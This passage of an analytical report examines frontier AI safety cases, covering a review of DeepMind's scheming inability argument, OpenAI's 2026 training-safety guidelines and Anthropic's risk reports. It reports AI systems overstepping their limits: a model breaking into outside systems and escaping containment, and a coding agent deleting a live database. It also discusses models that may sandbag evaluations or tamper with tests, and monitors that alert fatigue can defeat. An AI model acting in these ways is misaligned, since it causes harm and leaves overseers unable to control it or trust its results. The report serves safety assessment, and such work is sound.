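
This is the most useful proposal in the dispute, because it keeps the evaluations and connects them to a setting where someone could be hurt. But it is still a pattern that somebody has to fill in, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real systems. They also concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest objectives for frontier models, given how developers make them, and suggest concentrating on how people use the finished model. The later York complaint about arguments that start at release therefore seems somewhat demanding. The division of work also requires an organisation like the water company to write the system argument. A public chatbot has no such organisation between the developer and users, so the developer would have to write that part as well.

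## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case under external review

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. Like the cyber template, this was an inability argument, but it included results from a real model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed examination that people with a background in safety engineering have made of a published frontier AI safety case.

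### Two abilities

Phuong and colleagues held that a scheming model would need two abilities to do severe harm. Stealth is the ability to do something forbidden without being caught by whoever oversees the model. Situational awareness is knowledge of what language models are and of the setting in which this one runs, together with the ability to use that knowledge and to look for more. In outline, the argument runs:

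1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the need for stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited expert consensus for the need for awareness. The second premise relied on five tests of stealth, which compared the model with human volunteers, and eleven tests of awareness. DeepMind's models failed most of these tests.

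The second premise may be less secure than the word "or" makes it look. It fails only if DeepMind is wrong about both stealth and awareness. If each mistake had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 1%. But one cause could produce both mistakes. For example, both sets of tests might leave out tools that the model uses every day.

Barrett and colleagues also doubt that a model needs both stealth and awareness. A model with little awareness might find everything it needs in the instructions and files that staff give it, and one with little stealth could act openly if the people around it approved. Barrett and colleagues therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. With the same invented figures, the chance that at least one of these two findings is wrong is 19%.

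### The team and its method

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public documents, and had less contact with the developer than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Following a suggestion by Leveson, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

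They used Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed it with John Rushby, so the team was also trying out a member's own method.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making every step of an argument deductive where possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. At the hospital, "we control every hazard in the log" does not guarantee "the alarm is safe", because the log may be incomplete. The engineers would have to add the claim that the log is complete and find evidence for it. If they can't find any, everyone can at least see where the gap is.

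Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure that they describe compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the hospital claims that nurses test the oxygen alarm every day, and offers six months of signed sheets as evidence. If the nurses do test it, the chance of a complete set of signatures might be 95%. If they often sign without pressing the button, it might still be 90%. The score is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so the sheets are almost worthless. If a recorder inside the box logged each press, the chance of a complete log might be 95% if the nurses test the alarm every day and 5% if they often don't, for a score of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such scores,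 and think a rough judgement of "low" or "high" is often enough.

Three other parts of the method matter for the review:

- A theory is a self-contained argument for why a technique or component works, which engineers can check once and use again. A theory of sound testing might require that the pass marks are right, that the testers followed the procedure, and that they tested the same software that people will use.
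- The authors have to refute each defeater or accept it openly as a residual risk. Under *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, a safety case is incomplete until they have done so.
- A counter-case is a structured argument for the opposite of the main claim. It resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed.

The standard for the finished argument is that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

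### What the safety case left open

Barrett and colleagues first tried to find out what decision the safety case was meant to support, and could not tell. DeepMind cited it in the model card, the summary it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the safety case may have influenced the release. But DeepMind's framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory, so the safety case might have been only research.

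DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". In another paper it had left the exact threshold open because it thought society should decide which harms are severe. Khlaaf and West would agree with that principle, but without a threshold a reader cannot tell whether the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind should at least have said what scale of harm it meant. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

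The main claim was much broader than the argument. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without restricting this to scheming. In the abstract, DeepMind called the model only "almost certainly incapable". Barrett and colleagues understood the breadth to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That makes it partly a control argument, since it relies on oversight as well as on the model's inability, and DeepMind described the oversight only in general terms.

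The operating context was "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model, for what work, or who would check the results. It was also unclear whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and a large cloud computing business. A model that helps a few researchers could do much less damage than one that helps maintain software on billions of phones.

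DeepMind also did not publish a system model, which describes the parts of the system and how they interact. Barrett and colleagues drew up their own, with eleven components. These included the people who set tasks and approve results, the model's memory, its tools, the monitoring programs and the procedure for responding to incidents. DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself. A model that cannot work out where it is running may still get that information if the software around it supplies it.

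DeepMind described three threat models, in which an AI sabotages code, research or the company's decisions. It did not publish a hazard log, severity ratings or an argument that the list was complete, though these may exist inside the company.

The team found more routes to harm in its own search. In one, a model weakens the company's safety tools and a later model exploits this. In another, staff hand over more and more work until they no longer understand their own systems. In a third, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves a change without seeing the danger, and cloud services that hospitals and airlines rely on go down. The last two don't require the model to be stealthy, aware or misaligned. But the team found these routes by brainstorming, the kind of unstructured search that Mylius criticised, so its list may have gaps too.

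The safety case also lacked a criticality rating, which engineers use to decide how strong the evidence has to be. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, they consider how bad the harm could be (severity), how often people are exposed to the danger (exposure) and whether anyone could still prevent the harm once something goes wrong (controllability). Barrett and colleagues rated severity as high, exposure as substantial and controllability as uncertain, since scheming is by definition hard to notice. They say a similar combination in a car or an aircraft would require formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

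DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not state what change would end that period early. It was also trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumed were missing, such as planning and understanding its surroundings, which make a model more useful as well as more dangerous. Four months is also very short for a review. The external reviewers took three months to complete a single round and published eleven months after the safety case appeared, when the period DeepMind had given for it had already ended.

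### What the test results support

Barrett and colleagues judged each set of tests in three stages, asking whether the tasks represented the ability, whether the model really did badly at them, and whether it therefore lacked the ability in actual use.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the ability | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model did badly at the tasks | Moderate support | Moderate support |
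| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak support | Weak support |

Only the last row bears directly on safety. The model could have failed the awareness tests because it was bad at using tools or stopped too early. It might also develop awareness over several sessions, but most of the tests covered only one.

The tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tests used the same basic problem, in which the model had to realise it could not finish a task without changing a settings file. Barrett and colleagues therefore counted these eleven as about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with good awareness would fail any one test 30% of the time. The chance of it failing all eleven would be about one in 565,000 if the tests were independent, but the chance of it failing all three distinct tests would be one in 37. Of the five stealth tests, the team thought only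 two meaningfully supported the claim.

These ratings are judgements, and the team considered the probabilities too subjective to publish. The two members who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its results "not directly useful".

It is also unclear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed to the review. The team credits the method with helping it find important problems, but members had noticed many of them when they first read the safety case, shortly after studying the method. People with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. As with Mylius's study of STPA, only a comparison with a second team using another method could show what Assurance 2.0 added.

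The reviewers labelled ten of the 20 defeaters in their detailed list as ones DeepMind had already pointed out. These included that a model might work too fast for people to supervise, and that the human results used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind had therefore looked for weaknesses in its own argument, as Hawkins recommends, which also counts in its favour. But it did not estimate the risk that these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. It simply expected the argument to hold for the near future.

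### Three counter-cases

In each counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The first counter-case challenges the use of test results to prove that a model lacks an ability. Besides the overlap between tests, it raises the possibility that the model did badly on purpose. The results are trustworthy only if the model was unable or unwilling to do this, and a model capable of scheming would be the most likely to try. DeepMind acknowledged the problem but, according to the review, took no measures against it. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested extra training on the tasks and a comparison with earlier models. The reviewers also object that DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence without arguing that it was enough.

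DeepMind assumed that people would supervise a model at least as well as they supervise employees. According to the second counter-case, this may not hold because models work faster than people and produce more than people can read, and because reviewers tire, get used to alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

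Copies of a model also share the same faults, which makes the company's experience with employees a poor guide. If one Google employee in 10,000 (about 18 people) wanted to sabotage the company, and each had a 1% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that all of them failed, so a clean record would be unsurprising. A misaligned model running as 1,000 copies might make 1,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and had the same success rate, at least one would almost certainly succeed unless staff caught an early one and shut the other copies down.

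**Product and process.** Product assurance uses evidence about the thing itself, such as test results. Process assurance uses evidence about how people made it and how they will look after it. The third counter-case argues that product evidence alone cannot justify deploying a system that could do severe harm, for four reasons:

- The company may update the model, so that the tested version is no longer the one in use.
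- The testing software may have faults, or a model with access to it may have tampered with it.
- Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure if nobody has the authority to stop them.
- The people who run the tests may lack the necessary skills, or work in a company that does not learn from its mistakes.

The Ministry of Defence's preference for evidence about the product is a reason to give that evidence more weight, but a case should still include the other kind. The British nuclear industry requires both for complex software. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Adelard, describes the industry's "two-legged" justification. The manufacturer first shows that it followed good practice and makes up for any shortfall. Independent engineers then carry out their own checks. No technique may count towards both legs.

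An AI company would find this hard to copy today. Stroud asks what would count as good practice for making an AI model, and whether independent checks would be limited to testing it from the outside. Even so, DeepMind could have described who could withdraw Gemini from use and how it tracked changes to the model, since neither requires new science.

### Accidents and sabotage

The review's most concrete evidence against DeepMind's premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" is two incidents in which people with ordinary access made changes that normal controls failed to stop. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the estimate they cite gives £2.3 billion as the maximum. On 1 August 2012, the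 American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold in the team's definition of severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, and that one example is enough to refute both a premise that contains the word "cannot" and any general claim that severe harm requires stealth.

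But both events were accidents, and most of DeepMind's argument is about deliberate sabotage. If DeepMind narrowed its premise to say that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm on purpose unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, neither accident would contradict it. Nobody at CrowdStrike had a plan to conceal, while a saboteur has to worry about questions that an honest engineer can answer truthfully. Accidents also happen by chance among a huge number of harmless changes, so they do not show that someone could have produced the same result at will.

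They still make the narrower premise harder to believe. If one approved change can do a billion dollars of damage, a saboteur has to deceive reviewers only once and keep the secret only until the change takes effect. The saboteur might not need exceptional skill to get a harmful change approved if it looks like an honest mistake. Oversight that identifies the culprit a week later might not deter a model, though it can deter an employee who fears prison.

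The appendix to the review lists a better example without developing it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades, which a trader had hidden with fictitious ones. The trader deliberately deceived the bank's controls without setting out to harm the bank, and the loss was severe by the team's definition. DeepMind could reply that this took exceptional stealth, but it did not define "top human-level", so there is no way to tell whether the trader reached that level.

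The two accidents therefore don't refute the narrower claim, but it is still only a plausible assumption that DeepMind has to support. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They recommend either saying in the main claim that it covers only scheming or adding arguments that address the other routes to harm.

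If DeepMind narrowed the claim, another document would have to cover accidents caused by AI agents. Stroud cites a company founder's report from April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. The damage was far from severe in the sense used here, but a safety case about scheming would not cover such an accident even if the damage were severe.

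### Research exercise or release decision

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard is too strict if DeepMind meant the case only as research. A research paper can reasonably set out an argument and leave the hazard log for later, as AISI did with its sketches.

DeepMind's own publicity weakens this defence. In *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, a post about the work, the company's researchers said they were "confident" that the models could not cause severe harm through scheming in real deployment. Someone who read that sentence, or saw the safety case cited in the model card, could reasonably take either as a reason to consider the model safe. One sentence explaining the document's purpose would have prevented the confusion.

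However, the researchers wrote that DeepMind would have to keep reassessing the argument, and that they expected it to fail for future models. The company would then rely on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Clymer and colleagues had predicted this shift from inability arguments to control arguments.

DeepMind has since studied whether a model would be inclined to scheme, a question the review raised but did not pursue. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports tests of the later models Gemini 3.0 and 3.1. The researchers observed no scheming unless they added prompts that gave the model a hidden goal or encouraged it to think about its situation or act more independently. Without a hidden goal, scheming occurred with only two of ten such prompts, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These results could support an argument from trustworthiness,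 but they too come from behavioural tests, with many of the same limits.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument and the tests, because outsiders could not have found these faults otherwise. Barrett and colleagues call the work "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They say its gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind. They also worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

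But a review that arrives after the decision has little influence on it. Barrett and colleagues note that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. As outsiders, they had to spend their time filling the gaps themselves. They recommend that developers give trusted reviewers confidential access to material the developers cannot publish. They also recommend that the company, rather than named employees, sign as the author of a safety case that supports a deployment, because the company takes responsibility for the decision.

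### Why more tests would not be enough

DeepMind could fix many of these faults by defining its terms, describing the setting and adding more varied tests. Bloomfield and Rushby believe a deeper problem would remain, because testing a system from the outside cannot provide enough confidence for a critical decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, as an example of the rate engineers have to achieve against extreme risks. To support that rate with 95% confidence from tests alone, engineers would have to test for about three times as long, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

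AI developers can accumulate operating time faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate 342,000 years of operation in about four months. But the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test would invalidate the calculation.

Engineers reach such low rates by understanding the design as well as testing it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Their earlier paper illustrates this with the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. The best answer is that the core does not contain enough of the right material. This answer is much stronger than a calculation that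 an explosion is improbable, because it holds in every circumstance.

An inability argument is meant to provide this kind of certainty. If engineers could look inside Gemini and establish that it had no means of deceiving anyone, they would not need to imagine every situation in which it might try. But nobody understands a large model well enough to do that. DeepMind had to infer the inability from tests that Gemini failed, so its argument is closer to the calculation than to the missing material. Bloomfield and Rushby want theories that would justify the step "from something measured to something useful", and they think AI evaluation still lacks them.

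Their solution is to treat the model as an untrusted component and put a guard around it, a simpler program that checks what the model does and blocks anything dangerous. Engineers can understand and test the guard thoroughly, even if they cannot understand the model. For important systems, they would add several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. They would welcome training the model to behave better, but they say relying on that training for protection resembles "the fox guarding the henhouse".

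Bloomfield and Rushby go further than this argument requires. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem, and in 2025 they considered human-level AI remote and the attention to existential risk a distraction. Their forecast is harder to defend now because AI has advanced quickly since then. But the case against relying on tests does not depend on that forecast, and it would matter more for a more capable model.

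Guards work best where a dangerous action is easy to define. For example, Google could block any change that Gemini makes to access controls or monitoring software until someone on another team approves it. DeepMind could then base part of its safety case on the guard, which would be easier to examine than the absence of an ability. But such a guard would miss a harmful change to an ordinary program. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct results are hard to specify or check for in open-ended work such as programming, and that the checker may itself have to be an AI model.

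## OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training: who writes and who signs

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming covered a model the company had already trained. OpenAI found in 2026 that a model can do damage before its training is finished, and on 28 September the company proposed safety documents for the training process.

Over the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside computer systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The systems belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Many of those tasks involve writing and running programs, so a model can reach other people's computers before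 anyone has decided to release it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the kill switch failed.

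OpenAI published the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It says it is working on a framework to codify the practices.

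### What the documents should cover

The details here come from two Chinese press reports, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and ITHome's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). According to Bu, a safety case should cover three technical subjects.

The first is alignment training, which aims to stop a model from learning bad behaviour. People and programs check the training data and the graders, and look for tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. For containment, the company hardens and regularly attacks the closed environments in which models run, to find weaknesses, and keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. For monitoring, it runs programs that should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and sets a time limit for staff to respond to high-priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert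 in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

That last rule is good engineering, because the run stops if nobody acts. But it depends on a working stopping mechanism, and one of OpenAI's had just failed. In November the company announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

The rule also depends on staff reading alerts before they acknowledge them. Suppose agents in a training run produce a million records a day, of which 100 show real misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would raise about 5,100 alerts, and only about one in 50 would be real. If many of the alerts counted as high priority, tired staff could acknowledge them without reading them, and the run would continue.

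After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing part of the training to see whether the behaviour goes away. Employees can ask for the original records. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and, once the investigation was over, publish its findings and the changes it made. ITHome also reports that the company should be able to trace everything it used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading another model, so that it can undo the effects.

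Neither report mentions a systematic hazard analysis or a level of risk at which OpenAI would refuse to continue. As reported, the guidelines start with safeguards. Monitors for known kinds of misbehaviour are of limited use against kinds nobody has listed.

### Dissent and vetoes

The provisions on authorship and review go further than any in the 2024 safety frameworks. The table lists who does what, according to the two reports.

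| Person or body | Task | Can stop a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Answers the dissenting report, and so presumably writes the safety case | Not stated |
| Author of the dissenting report | Looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk | Not stated |
| Head or vice president of research | Reviews the safety case | Yes, alone |
| Head of safety | Reviews the safety case | Yes, alone |
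| Chief scientist | Reviews the safety case | Yes, alone |
| Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee | Have access to the safety case | Not stated |
| Auditors | Have enough access to check its claims | Not stated |

The dissenting report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed. Bu attributes the report to "another team member", in a Chinese phrase that could mean a colleague on the training team or somebody from a different team. The difference matters because a colleague on the training team knows the run better, but may have spent months on it and may share a manager with the people who wrote the safety case.

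The individual vetoes change who holds power. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Under the new guidelines, the head of safety could block a training run that everyone else wanted.

Three people with vetoes are more likely to catch a fatal flaw than one only if each makes their own judgement. If each has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 87.5% when they judge independently, but still 50% when the second and third simply follow the first. The Nimrod safety case also passed through several organisations, each of which could have objected.

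Months before OpenAI's models got out, two employees emailed senior executives warning that security was inadequate, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. Under the guidelines, a warning like this could go into the dissenting report, and the training team would have to answer it. That is better than an email that an executive can ignore, but executives with a release date to meet would still make the final decision.

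Dissent also depends on staff feeling safe enough to write it. Within a week of the post, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

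An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who was right about the dismissals. Either way, an employee who has to write the next dissenting report may be unsure which criticisms are welcome, and will probably write a more cautious one.

### Who is qualified to sign

The two press reports identify the reviewers by job title and do not mention their qualifications. A chief scientist at OpenAI should understand reinforcement learning very well, and a head of safety should know how models have misbehaved before. But neither necessarily knows how to run a hazard analysis or recognise when an argument has left something out.

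Some fields are stricter than others about who signs a safety case. NHS software, for example, needs a registered clinician's signature. An AI company could not easily copy this rule, because no professional body registers people as competent to judge a training run. It could still require one of the reviewers to have experience of safety cases in another industry, or whoever writes the dissenting report to have training in a method such as STPA. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case included people from both fields, so such teams are possible.

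Declining to veto a safety case also differs from signing it. The person who authorises a British military safety case report accepts responsibility for it. A reviewer who doesn't use a veto has said nothing about the risk, and may have assumed that the other two reviewers had read the document more carefully. OpenAI could close this gap with very little extra work by having each reviewer state in writing which risks remain and why they are acceptable.

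According to ITHome, the guidelines make the senior managers in charge of a run, such as the head or vice president of research, responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. This goes part of the way towards creating a duty holder. It gives the people with the most influence over a run a personal reason to care about the safety case's argument, which nobody on the Nimrod project seems to have had.

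The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, a research leader's performance review presumably also covers whether the model was finished on time and how good it was, which are easier to measure than a risk that didn't materialise. If the review penalised incidents as such, it could also encourage managers to report fewer of them. OpenAI would do better to reward candid safety cases and prompt responses, and the rule could be read that way. Second, a research leader can be both responsible for the run and one of the three reviewers. The person responsible should sign, but that signature can't also count as an independent check.

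### Who answers in law

A bad performance review is not a legal penalty, and under OpenAI's existing arrangements the legal duties fall on companies. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* names OpenAI Ireland Limited for European law and OpenAI OpCo LLC for Californian law. Similarly, the duty holder in engineering practice is often an organisation.

The larger gap is in what the legal documents cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the two sets of laws, applies to released models, and to internal use in some cases where a model might get round oversight, so it may not cover an accident during training. Outsiders can at least hold the company to a published commitment. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised and might have broken California's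 law (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a complaint would be harder to bring over the training guidelines, which OpenAI describes as early and expects to revise.

Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a claim to be outside the chain of command. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, so it does not answer to the company's managers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for how OpenAI handled its models' escape, because state attorneys general obtained commitments about such decisions when the company restructured.

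The committee is less independent than this suggests. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to another campaign, *OpenAI Report Card*. One of the other two, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the committee can halt a model's release. It is less clear that it could stop a training run, and the reported guidelines give it access to the safety case but no vote. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November are a separate arrangement, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found their access much narrower than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

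So all three people with a stated veto work for OpenAI. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving cars, also allows an in-house assessor, but only one who is independent of the people who build the system and write its safety case. The head of research plainly would not meet that test, though the head of safety might.

### Starting before release

Feakins and colleagues complained that AI developers begin their safety cases with a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines address much of that complaint. They apply while the company can still change the data, the graders and the containment, and the safety case has to stay valid during the training run. They also include a provision that the Nimrod safety case lacked. If someone discovers a new security hole that undermines the argument, OpenAI is supposed to start procedures to pause every run that relied on that argument.

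Training also suits the engineers' methods better than release does, because a training run takes place on computers the company controls, with tools it has chosen and staff it can name. In that respect it is more like a chemical plant than a product. Engineers could list the connections to the outside world, ask how each could fail, and find out who is on call overnight. OpenAI is right that new capabilities make a model hard to predict, but that does much less to excuse the company for not knowing which of its own computers can reach the internet.

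Some important decisions are still made before reinforcement learning starts, including the design of the model and the text it first learns from. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI not to proceed with developments that make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. If OpenAI has already chosen such a design, it can only report in the safety case for the next stage that one of the case's three technical subjects has become more difficult.

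David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that the company's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". The two training pauses fit that description, since both followed incidents. They show that OpenAI will stop an expensive run, but a safety case is supposed to give it a reason to stop before anything has gone wrong.

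### Westover's objection

Some people who want AI development to slow down think safety cases are the wrong way to slow it. Westover (2026) argues against a popular safety-case proposal in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under the proposal, a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if outside auditors are not convinced.

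Westover has two main objections. The first is that the proposal covers only deployment, although thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, from a company that never released it. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model before trying to stop may also be unable to stop in time. The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects the result to be "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before but with a stamp of approval.

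The first objection applies only partly to OpenAI's guidelines, because they cover training and include the security of the research systems. The second applies more strongly to the guidelines than to the proposal Westover had in mind, because that proposal let outside auditors halt development, whereas OpenAI keeps the vetoes inside the company.

An obvious reply is that the company bears the burden of proof. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, an honest reviewer has to reject every case, and training stops. Westover even lists the possibility of pausing for too long among the proposal's lesser faults. But the prediction of safetywashing concerns what reviewers will do under pressure, and the Nimrod is a discouraging precedent. The people who signed its safety case could draw on decades of established method, which AI reviewers lack.

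Westover and the engineers both distrust the documents, but for different reasons. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies leave out existing methods and should do the work properly. Westover thinks current risk assessment would probably fail to block dangerous models, and prefers rules that need less judgement. One such rule would forbid companies to use any model for AI research until six months after they made it. An inspector could check a date far more easily than an argument, but the rule would not stop a model from escaping during its own training, which is what OpenAI's guidelines are about. Westover also wants a science of risk assessment, and attempting safety cases is one way to find out what that science lacks. Buhl and colleagues recommended writing experimental safety cases for similar reasons, as long as nobody relied on them yet.

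OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star", which is more candid than giving the name to a set of test results. A reader of the post is unlikely to think that OpenAI has already shown its training to be safe. Khlaaf and West feared that officials would mistake an AI company's document for an established safety case, and the word "towards" in the post's title largely prevents that mistake.

It doesn't prevent the problem that worries Westover. OpenAI says that documentation, ideally a safety case, should come before a run continues. A run could therefore go ahead with a document that falls short of a safety case, and the post's opening sets no deadline for reaching the full standard and no minimum to apply until then. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often reviewers used a veto, along with the dissenting reports on runs that later went wrong. OpenAI has promised to publish findings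 after serious incidents, but a week after the guidelines came out, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about such incidents.

OpenAI has since taken up the idea of stopping points more publicly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described safeguards for research, internal use and release. On 30 November, the day Westover's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, in a post quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they crossed each threshold, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company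 left open where that threshold would be and what a developer would have to do to pass.

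## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews as a test of independent assessment

OpenAI's guidelines give a veto only to the company's own managers. Anthropic also keeps the final decision, but since October 2025 it has published arguments about how dangerous its models are and let METR, a non-profit evaluator, check those arguments against confidential evidence. These reviews give some idea of how independent assessment of a frontier model works in practice.

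### A safety case by another name

Anthropic calls these documents risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for obligations the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time promised an "affirmative case" for more capable models. They concluded that the risk of the models contributing substantially to a catastrophe on their own initiative was very low but not fully negligible.

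The name is close to the "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod inquiry, and the contents are close to a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that the company had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The part on misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend, does not use the term "safety case" in its headings, but it sets out eight numbered claims:

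1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment in all settings that Anthropic has missed.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is expected to do little harm.
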